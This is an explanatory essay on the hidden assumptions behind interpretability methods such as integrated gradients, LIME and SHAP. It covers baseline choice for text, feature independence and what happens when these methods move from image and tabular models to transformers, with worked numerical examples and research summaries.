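# Structural assumptions in interpretability methods and what happens when the methods move to new kinds of model

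## What interpretability methods take for granted

Interpretability methods are ways of finding out why a machine-learning model produces a particular output. Some highlight the regions of a photograph that count most towards its classification. Others alter numbers inside a language model and record how its answer changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three lines of work in the field, which became prominent roughly one after another: models simple enough to need no separate explanation, such as small decision trees; methods that explain a single decision of a large network; and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal mechanisms behind a whole class of decisions.

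Researchers developed most interpretability methods for one kind of model, often an image classifier or a model of tabular data, and later applied them to other kinds. The original setting is the method's source domain, and the new one is its target domain. The formulas usually carry over unchanged, but whether they still mean anything depends on facts about the source domain that may not hold in the target domain.

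### Functions, features and attributions

A model is a function that uses arithmetic to turn an input x into an output f(x). The input consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, the columns of a loan application or the words of a sentence. An attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines such a method formally as one that takes an input [x₁, …, x_N] and a chosen output and returns contributions [R₁, …, R_N]. Many methods measure these contributions against a baseline, a reference value that stands for the feature being absent. The usual baseline for images is zero.

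A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one, and whose parameters people read as the explanation. The best-known example is LIME, which switches parts of an input on and off, records the outputs and fits a weighted sum to them. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular attribution methods all amount to fitting a linear surrogate near the input, differing only in which altered inputs they fit and how they measure the misfit. They also proved that however well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood of an input, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error, over all inputs, of the best surrogate available. If the model is itself linear, this bound is zero and so imposes no limit.

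### A model on which the methods agree

In the model y = 3a + 2b, the input a = 2, b = 5 gives y = 16. The baseline is zero for both features. Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, sets one feature to its baseline and records how much the output falls. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 16 to 10, so a gets 6, and the same procedure gives b 10. Gradient × input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 for a and 2 × 5 = 10 for b. Integrated gradients averages that slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input before multiplying by the change in the feature. It also gives 6 and 10, because the slope is the same everywhere on the path.

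Shapley values average a feature's effect over every possible order of switching the features on. Switching on a first raises the output from 0 to 6, and switching it on after b raises the output from 10 to 16, so the average is again 6. A LIME-style surrogate recovers 6 and 10 as its weights and fits the model exactly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proves that on any linear model with a zero baseline, occlusion, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all return exact Shapley values.

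Unlike the other methods, the plain gradient returns 3 and 2. These numbers measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each feature, not each feature's share of the 16. Ancona and colleagues (2017) call the first kind of attribution "local" and the second "global".

Four conditions hold here. The *baseline* is meaningful because, if a and b count deliveries from two suppliers, zero is an ordinary value that means no deliveries. *Independence* holds because a can fall to zero while b stays at 5, and the result is still an input that could occur. *Additivity* holds because the output is a sum of separate contributions from a and b, with no term that depends on both. *Locality* holds because the intermediate product 3a carries information only about a.

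Of these conditions, additivity makes the methods agree when they share a baseline. The other two affect what the numbers mean. Suppose a is the floor area of a house and b is its number of rooms. No house has five rooms and no floor area, so a and b are not independent, but every calculation above would still give 6 and 10.

A single product term is enough to break additivity. If y = 3a + 2b + ab, the same input gives 26. Occlusion and gradient × input now attribute 16 to a and 20 to b, for a total of 36, which is ten more than the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute 11 and 15. These sum to 26 because both methods happen to split the product term evenly, but nothing in the model justifies an even split.

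Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found the same divide on a real network. They trained two small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal state of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites such a state as a sum of a few learned directions. On the linear classifier, integrated gradients, gradient × input and SHAP (a widely used implementation of Shapley values) give identical attributions. On the other classifier, which had one non-linear hidden layer, the correlations between the three methods' rankings of 116 features ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

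The two researchers then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the shift in its predictions between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The three identical rankings from the linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.256 with the size of that shift, and no significant correlation with its direction. Part of this gap arises because the attributions explain the classifiers, while the test measures GPT-2. Still, the three methods were a poor guide to GPT-2 despite their perfect agreement, so agreement between methods cannot replace a test against the model itself.

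### Structural assumptions, and what they are not

A structural assumption is a condition on the data or the model that must hold for a method's output to have its claimed meaning, but that the method does not check. Baseline, independence, additivity and locality are all assumptions of this kind.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives a mathematical reason why some such condition is unavoidable, at least for tabular data. The model is treated as one of a set of possible functions. Its prediction at one point rules out some of them, and the explanation at that point rules out more. The explanation counts as informative only if the functions that remain can label a random sample of points in fewer ways than before. A gradient is therefore uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have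 any slope at one point and bend away immediately afterwards. The gradient becomes informative if there is a low enough limit on the function's slopes and on how sharply it bends. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for trees of small depth. The limit has to come from other knowledge of the model, since computing a gradient does not verify it.

Three other sources of error look similar to a violated assumption. One is a bug, such as a sign error that makes the code return −6 for a. Correcting the code fixes that error but would not fix a violated assumption.

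Approximation error, unlike error from a structural assumption, shrinks with more computation. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the features, and Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. Beyond that, practitioners sample subsets, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. In the house example, a larger sample would only give a more precise average over houses that cannot exist. A linear surrogate for a curved function is a borderline case. People call it an approximation too, but more samples cannot make a linear function match a curved one, so it belongs with the structural assumptions.

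A user can also misread the result of a method that works as promised. In the linear example, b gets 10 and a gets 6, so someone might conclude that the model gives b the larger weight, but b's weight is 2 and a's is 3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study that found apparent social emotion in a dead fish, describes a subtler case involving a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal state. This one predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with non-trivial accuracy from a language model with entirely random weights. Such accuracy doesn't prove that a network computes sentiment, since this network had never learned anything.

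### The transformer, the reward model and the agent

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It then uses an embedding table to convert each token into a vector. In the larger of the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the list has 201,088 entries and each vector has 2,880 numbers.

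That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this description the starting point for taking transformers apart, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Each layer makes two additions, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write in essence as:

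x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. For position i, an attention head computes a score s_ij for each position j that it may draw on, in a language model i itself and the positions before it. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The weights sum to one, so a higher weight for one position leaves less for the others. The gpt-oss models have an extra learned term in the denominator, which lets a head give almost no weight to any token. The head computes a vector from each of those positions, takes the weighted average of these vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at position i. Each gpt-oss layer has 64 such heads. The feed-forward block applies a non-linear function to each position separately.

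Both equations leave out normalisation. Before each block, gpt-oss divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that the block receives numbers of similar size. Zhang and colleagues omit this step to keep the additive structure easy to see, and Elhage and colleagues also set it aside. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a change in one contribution rescales all the others. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix that turns it into one score, or logit, for every token on the list. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

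None of the four conditions from the linear model is guaranteed in a transformer. The vocabulary has no token that plainly means "no word", and the words of a sentence constrain one another. Because of softmax and normalisation, the effects of the inputs do not simply add up. Attention also mixes information across positions, so the vector at the position of "dog" in a deep layer may no longer represent "dog". In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) use the term "token continuity assumption" for the belief that such a vector still represents its original token. In their experiments, the similarity between a position's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially by the middle layers.

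A reward model is usually a language model with its last step replaced so that it outputs a single score for a whole response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the training signal depends only on the difference between the two scores.

An agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the fixed mapping y = f(x) of an ordinary predictor with the agent's trajectory, which is the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run and succeeds or fails as a whole.

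### How a method fails when it moves

When a method moves to a new kind of model, the quantity it computes is sometimes no longer defined. A gradient describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change in a feature. A pixel's brightness can change by a small amount, but tokens are discrete, so the gradient with respect to a token is undefined. Han and colleagues therefore restrict their analysis of gradient methods to continuous inputs. In practice, researchers take the gradient with respect to the token's embedding vector instead. This gradient is defined, but it describes the effect of changing the embedding, and almost all the points around an embedding correspond to no token. Since the original formula cannot be applied to tokens, researchers must at least make a visible decision about what to compute instead.

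In other cases the quantity exists but is relevant to a different question. Imagine two reward models that give identical scores, except that one adds ten points to every response when the prompt contains the word "please". Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the ten points cancel and both models fit the data equally well. Yet occlusion over the whole input credits "please" with ten more points in one model than in the other. This is correct for the raw score, but it does not explain why the model prefers one response to another, which is what people want to know. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that reward models are proxies trained from comparisons and do not measure anything on an absolute scale.

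An interpretability method's failure is hardest to catch when the method gives a plausible but wrong answer with no warning. The logit lens, a method from language models, applies the unembedding to vectors in the middle of the network to find out which word each position favours. Researchers applied the idea to vision transformers, which process square patches of an image instead of tokens, and read the scores as a map of where the network finds the object. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) checked such maps against images with known object outlines. In ViT-B/16, a standard image classifier, the object's patches scored higher on average than the background in 98.4% of images. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and in the version with the same patch size, the object's patches scored higher on average in 2.0% of images.

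The reversal also occurs in models that don't handle captions. DeiT-S/16, an accurate ordinary classifier, came out at 1.4%. If the map for a photograph of an elephant highlights the grass, a viewer can notice the error. But when nobody knows in advance what the right map looks like, an inverted map can be mistaken for a discovery.

Each method below has a main assumption that is reasonable in one setting but needs checking in another, where researchers have already applied the method or might be tempted to.

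| Method | Source domain | Structural assumption | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Image classifiers | Baseline: some reference input stands for absence | Text and language models |
| Shapley values and SHAP | Tables of data | Independence: one feature can change while the rest stay put and the input stays realistic | Words in a sentence, internal features |
| Local surrogate models for program code | Compiled programs | A simple model fits nearby inputs, and neighbouring features matter together | Transformers and other kinds of sequence |
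| Scores passed backwards from layer to layer | Image classifiers without attention | Additivity: the output divides into separate contributions | Transformers with softmax and normalisation |
| Logit lens, attention maps, patch maps | Final layers of language models, convolutional image classifiers | Locality: an internal position describes the matching place in the input | Middle layers, vision transformers |
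| Swapping parts of the internal state between runs (activation patching) | Causal models with named variables | The state divides into parts that each hold one variable | Residual streams |
| Sparse autoencoders | Small language models | Concepts are directions, and few are active at once | Large language models and other networks |
| Removing heads or layers (ablation) | Hiding regions of an image | A part can be absent while the rest works as before | Components of a transformer |
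| Attribution of a single score | Classifiers | The output means something on its own | Reward models |
| Attribution of a single prediction | Fixed mappings y = f(x) | One input and one output contain what needs explaining | Agents and their trajectories |

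## Choosing a value for an absent word

A supplier can make zero deliveries, so zero was a sensible baseline for the model y = 3a + 2b. It is harder to choose a number to represent an absent word. The difficulty is easiest to see in integrated gradients, because the baseline appears in its formula and people have applied it to text from the start. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method with examples from image, text and chemistry models.

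### From a baseline to a score

Integrated gradients corrects a fault in the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has a single feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient attributes none of the output to the feature, even though the output depends on nothing else.

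Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Each point on the line is x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1, so all features move together. In full, the score of feature i is its distance from the baseline times its average slope:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

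That match is an instance of a general property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the change between its two ends. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. It also provides a check on the calculation. A computer has to replace the integral with a sum over a finite number of points, usually 20 to 300, and if the scores don't add up to the difference in output, the user needs more points. But the equation holds for any baseline, so a perfect match is evidence that the approximation is good, not that the baseline was sensible.

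Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero. The scores then add up to roughly f(x) itself, and a reader can treat them as shares of the prediction without thinking about the baseline. (This needs an output with a meaningful zero, which a reward model's score lacks.)

### Why black seemed natural

For image classifiers, the three researchers used a black image as the baseline. It is a valid input, the network's score for any object is close to zero, and most people would accept it as a picture of nothing. The baseline should contain no signal, in addition to having a low score. Someone could make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, but if the altered photograph were the baseline, traces of it could appear in the explanation of an elephant picture. An image of pure noise would also qualify,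 as the researchers acknowledge, but black may give cleaner pictures.

The problem comes from the first factor in the formula, x_i − x′_i. If a pixel has the same value as the baseline, this factor is zero, and so is the pixel's score, however steep the slope. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed this effect in explanations of Inception V4, an accurate image classifier. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the prediction "killer whale". With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is also zero, blood sugar gets a score of zero, although that level would be fatal.

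In a sense the method is working correctly here, because a missing feature should get no credit. But black can be a whale's actual colour as well as a stand-in for a missing feature.

Sturmfels and colleagues tried several replacements. A blurred copy of the image gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. The image that differs as much as possible from the original has no blind spot, but it contains much information about the original and so represents absence poorly. Random noise matches a few pixels by chance. Averaging the scores over many noise images removes most of the effect of these matches, but someone must choose the noise distribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether this merely postpones the problem.

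Their plots also show that the output for the correct class rises steeply near the black end of the path and then flattens, so most of the attribution comes from very dark versions of the photograph. The baseline therefore affects the scores more than its role as one endpoint of the path suggests.

### Stand-ins for a missing word

For text, the path runs through the space of embedding vectors. The method scores each entry of a word's vector and adds up the scores to get the word's score. The baseline needs a vector for each position, and researchers have mostly chosen from four options.

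Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero vector, though they concede that it is not a valid input to a text network because it does not correspond to any text. They defend the choice by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients highlighted no discernible pattern in a question-answering example, and suggests that the zero baseline may be the cause.

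The padding token is filler that makes short sentences as long as longer ones. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the token's embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to that of a word with a definite meaning. That word would tend to get a low score because it is so close to the baseline, like a black pixel compared with a black image.

Enguehard prefers the mask token. Models such as BERT are trained to predict words hidden behind this token, so its vector has stood in for many different words. But such a model treats a masked position as holding an unknown word, so the mask does not represent the absence of a word. GPT-2 and many other models that predict the next word have no mask token. The average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary is available for every model, but like the zero vector, it normally corresponds to no token.

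The choice of baseline combines with other choices to produce several versions of the same method. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) includes eight versions of integrated gradients, one for each combination of baseline (zero or mask), number of steps (100 or 1,000) and output (probability or logit). The number of steps affects only the accuracy of the approximation, while changing the baseline or the output changes the quantity being approximated.

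A small example shows how much can depend on the baseline. Suppose a sentence has two tokens, each embedding is a single number, and the model multiplies them: f = e₁ × e₂. For the input (2, 3), the output is 6.

The path from the baseline (0, 0) is (2α, 3α). The slope with respect to e₁ is e₂, which averages 1.5 along the path, so the first token's credit is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope with respect to e₂ is e₁, which averages 1, so the second token's credit is also 3 (1 × 3).

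From the baseline (1, 4), the path is (1 + α, 4 − α). Along it, e₂ averages 3.5 and the first token moves by 1, so the first token's attribution is 3.5. The average of e₁ is 1.5 and the second token moves by −1, from 4 to 3, so its attribution is −1.5.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
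| (1, 4) | 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 |

The second token's attribution is positive in one row and negative in another. Both signs are correct, because going from 0 to 3 raises the product and going from 4 to 3 lowers it. Completeness holds in every row, so it can't determine which baseline to use. The advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero doesn't settle the choice either, because (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have an output of exactly zero but divide the credit quite differently.

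### The path between words

Even with an agreed baseline, the straight line from the baseline to the input causes a problem. Almost no point between two embeddings corresponds to a token, so the method averages gradients at vectors that never occurred in training. This is less of a problem for images, since a half-dimmed photograph is still a photograph.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Their algorithm starts at the input word and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word. Some entries of the anchor's vector will fall outside the range between the corresponding entries of the input word and the baseline. The algorithm shifts these into the range so that every entry moves steadily in one direction along the path. The adjusted vector becomes the next point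 on the path, and the search starts again from the anchor. The method then adds up slope times step along the whole path.

They compared the two paths on three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three sets of film reviews, with the padding token as the baseline. On SST-2, the bent path reduced the average distance from a path point to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT. To judge the explanations, they replaced the highest-scoring 20% of words with padding and measured the change in the log-probability of the model's prediction, where a larger drop is better. The change was −0.950 for the straight path and −1.259 for the better of two versions of the bent path. The bent path did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

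It's less clear that closeness to words was the reason. The correlation between the distance measure and the drop in log-probability averaged only 0.32 over the nine combinations, and for RoBERTa on one of the datasets it was −0.68. Enguehard then repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, and the ordinary straight path had the larger drop in all nine. On DistilBERT and SST-2, the drop was −1.96 for the straight path and −1.69 for the non-linear one. He concluded that this seems to undermine the idea that the gaps between words matter much. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) still propose another non-linear path near real words in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, and report better results than existing methods on almost all their metrics.

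Enguehard worried instead that when all the words move towards the baseline at once, the half-way sentence may mean something else entirely. His sequential version moves one word at a time and holds the others fixed, which assumes that they can sensibly stay as they are (the independence condition). It scored better than the standard method in most of his tests, but it loses completeness for the sentence as a whole because each word has its own baseline.

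Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tested all four stand-ins on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They deleted the top-scoring words, or kept only those, and recorded the change in the rating. The mask baseline did worst on both tests in all four datasets, though the differences were small. It did best on a third criterion, the numerical error of the integral. The zero vector gave the baseline output closest to zero for most text lengths, and they chose it. Enguehard's sequential version took ten times as long to compute and improved only one measure, for texts of up to about ten tokens.

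Enguehard had tested RoBERTa models too, so the type of network alone can't explain the disagreement. The best baseline seems to depend on the task and the criterion, and nobody has a rule for predicting it.

### Sentences unlike the training data

All these comparisons judge an explanation by removing words, which requires deciding what to put in their place. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) measured how much this decision matters. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways: cutting them out, replacing them with the mask token, replacing them with zero vectors, blocking the attention to them, and averaging the prediction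 over plausible substitutes from another language model.

All five methods removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy comes from how they removed them. Using the mask token and blocking attention lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. For RoBERTa on the same task, deleting the tokens lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

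Accuracy was often more than ten points lower with plausible substitutes than with the best replacement method, which is odd if accuracy measures how unfamiliar an input is, as Hase and colleagues intend. A likely explanation is that a plausible word can turn a sentence into an ordinary one with a different meaning. Accuracy is therefore a rough measure of familiarity, though this doesn't affect the result for zero vectors, which have no meaning of their own.

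When a mask replaces a word, the model really does give a different output, and an explanation can report that difference accurately even if the masked input is unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues accept this, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data. For example, if a BERT model is fine-tuned to rate the sentiment of single words, masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data. The model's output for that token depends largely on earlier training, settings and the random starting weights, and every explanation compares the real word with this arbitrary number. This is a good argument, and it also weakens the case for the mask token, which was trained before fine-tuning and on a different task.

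Hase and colleagues address this by adding a copy of each training example with the same label but most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On SNLI, BERT became up to 22.9 points more accurate on sentences with missing tokens, and the differences between ways of removing tokens almost disappeared. But the explanations often scored worse afterwards. In one comparison, the score for how far confidence falls when the chosen words are removed dropped by 24.16 points. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were too high, because it is easy to find deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme when it wasn't trained on similar inputs.

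This remedy produces a new model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one, but developers can plan for it from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore masked tokens. The share of masked tokens in training varies from none to all, so partly and fully masked sentences are familiar inputs. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Points halfway between a word and a mask would still be unfamiliar, so this training would fix the baseline of integrated gradients but not the path.

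### Scores where there is nothing to find

A more basic test is to apply the methods to data in which no token predicts the label. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. They fine-tuned BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on this data ten times each, and the models performed at chance level. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest in each of a thousand test sequences. Without bias, the top-ranked tokens would be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the kinds of token.

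The attribution was not spread evenly. On a scale from 0 (even) to 1, the plain gradient's position bias on the strings of full stops and commas was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients was less biased, at 0.11 and 0.16, or 0.31 and 0.34 in a variant with an extra multiplication by the input. With ModernBERT, it was also biased towards full stops over commas. On sequences of varied punctuation, ModernBERT's average position bias was far lower than BERT's (0.06 against 0.30), but its average bias towards particular tokens was higher (0.29 against 0.19).

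Part of the result may reflect the models themselves, since a model trained on noise may develop arbitrary habits, such as relying on the first token, which the attributions would correctly report. But the methods disagreed about the same models, so they can't all have been faithful. Kamp and colleagues also found a milder version of the effect in models that had learned a real task. These models detected statements of cause and effect almost perfectly in three-sentence texts, with the sentences arranged in all six possible orders, yet the explanations for BERT still favoured the last sentence. The study did not vary the baseline of integrated gradients, so it is unknown how much of that method's bias comes from the baseline.

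### The baseline as a choice of question

One reply to much of this is that the search for the correct baseline rests on a misunderstanding. A score explains why the output is f(x) rather than f(x′), so changing x′ changes the question. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) summarize the role of the reference as "Compared to what?" and hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They argue that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct.

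This reply is plainly right for the example with two tokens, where the scores 3 and −1.5 are correct answers to different questions. It is a weaker defence of the baselines people use in practice. Someone might ask why the model rated this review higher than the same review with "fine" in place of "superb", but hardly anyone wants to know why it rated the review higher than a row of zero vectors. If the output at the baseline also depends on the random seed, as Hase and colleagues fear, the answer partly reflects chance in training. The reply shows that there is no single right baseline, but some baselines can still be wrong for a given purpose.

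A ranking of words therefore means little without its baseline. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. For integrated gradients on text, the results above suggest reporting which vector replaced the words, which special tokens stayed in place, the model's output at the baseline, whether the explained output was a probability or a logit, and how closely the scores summed to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Running the method again with a second baseline takes little extra work. If "not" has a large negative score against the zero vector, the padding token and the mask token, the choice among them hardly matters for that word. If its sign changes, any claim about the word has to name the baseline too.

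## Treating features as independent

With tabular data, a method does not have to choose a single baseline. To estimate what a model would predict for a house without knowing its floor area, the method can substitute floor areas from other houses and average the predictions. The result depends on which houses it uses. If the house has five rooms, the method can use houses with any number of rooms, or only those with about five. LIME and the usual version of SHAP ignore the number of rooms when they fill in the floor area, so they treat the two features as independent.

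### How LIME samples a table

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for text and images. The public software also handles tables, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains what its default settings do.

The software divides the range of each feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data. To make an artificial row, it picks a bin at random for each feature separately and then draws a value from within that bin. It also writes down a 1 for every feature that landed in the same bin as in the row under explanation, and a 0 for every other feature. The model predicts an output f(x_i) for each artificial row x_i, and LIME fits a weighted sum of the ones and zeros, z_i, to these outputs by minimising

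Σ_i π_i × (f(x_i) − β₀ − β·z_i)²

The weight π_i is exp(−n_i / 2ν²), where n_i is the number of zeros in z_i and ν sets how quickly the weight falls. The coefficients β are the explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model doesn't use. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. These are good properties, but they don't guarantee that the artificial rows could exist. If two columns always hold the same value, only 4 of the 16 combinations of bins can occur. LIME draws all 16 equally often, so at least three-quarters of its rows are impossible. The weights make this worse, because a row in which only one of the two columns changed bin is always impossible but counts for more than a realistic row in which both changed together.

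### What a Shapley value needs to know

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the players. Here the features are the players. With M features, the score of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The value function v(S) is the payoff when only the features in S are known.

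The formula leaves v(S) open, and most models can't run with empty columns, so someone has to decide what happens to the features outside S. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, defined v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the known values. This is the conditional version:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

That average is hard to compute, so they assumed independence and took the missing features from the data as a whole. This is the marginal version, where R stands for the features outside S:

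v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Kernel SHAP finds the scores with a weighted linear fit like LIME's, but with weights that make the solution equal to the Shapley values. To evaluate the model on a subset S of the features, it keeps their values from the input being explained and copies the remaining values from training rows. Values copied from the same row are consistent with one another, but they may not fit the features in S.

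### A duplicated feature

Suppose that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and that x₂ always equals x₁. Each is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, so each has a mean of 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1.

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal version draws x₁ from all the data and gets an average of 0. The conditional version uses the fact that x₁ must be 1 whenever x₂ is 1.

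With two features, both weights in the Shapley formula are ½. The marginal score is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 for x₁ and ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 for x₂. The conditional score is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 for both features.

The marginal version evaluates the model at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which never occur. This is harmless if the formula really is f = x₁. But a model trained on this data could just as well have learned g = 11x₁ − 10x₂, which gives the same output as f on every input that does occur. The marginal scores for g are 11 and −10. They describe g correctly, but g differs from f only on inputs for which the training data contains no examples.

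The conditional version assigns 0.5 to each feature for both functions because it uses only inputs that occur in the real data. The drawback is that x₂ gets half the credit in f, even though removing x₂ from f would not change any output.

### Which version is right

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, aimed for the conditional version and treated the independence assumption as an error to correct. They kept Kernel SHAP's linear fit and changed how it fills in missing features. One of their methods fits a multivariate normal distribution to the table and draws the missing values from it, conditional on the known ones. Another gives more weight to training rows whose values are close to the known ones. In simulations with a linear model and three normally distributed features, all their methods beat the original Kernel SHAP once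 the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this improves the wrong quantity. They distinguish a property of the world from the number someone enters into a program. Real houses with more rooms tend to have more floor area, but a user can type in any floor area, and the output depends only on that number. In causal inference, setting a value by hand is called an intervention. The average output after an intervention on the features in S is exactly the marginal v(S), so on this view Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was the right quantity from the start. Their main example is a version of the duplicated feature. In their experiments on linear models, the marginal scores were closer to the truth than the conditional ones.

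The two sets of experiments can't show which method is better, because they use different ground truths. Aas and colleagues measured the distance to exact conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues used each coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. In both cases, the method that estimates the chosen ground truth performed best.

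Janzing and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of what a program does with its inputs, but people also ask other questions. For example, a lender's model might ignore an applicant's ethnicity but rely on a postcode that largely reveals it. The marginal score for ethnicity would then be zero, while the conditional score can show the connection, which may be what an auditor wants to know.

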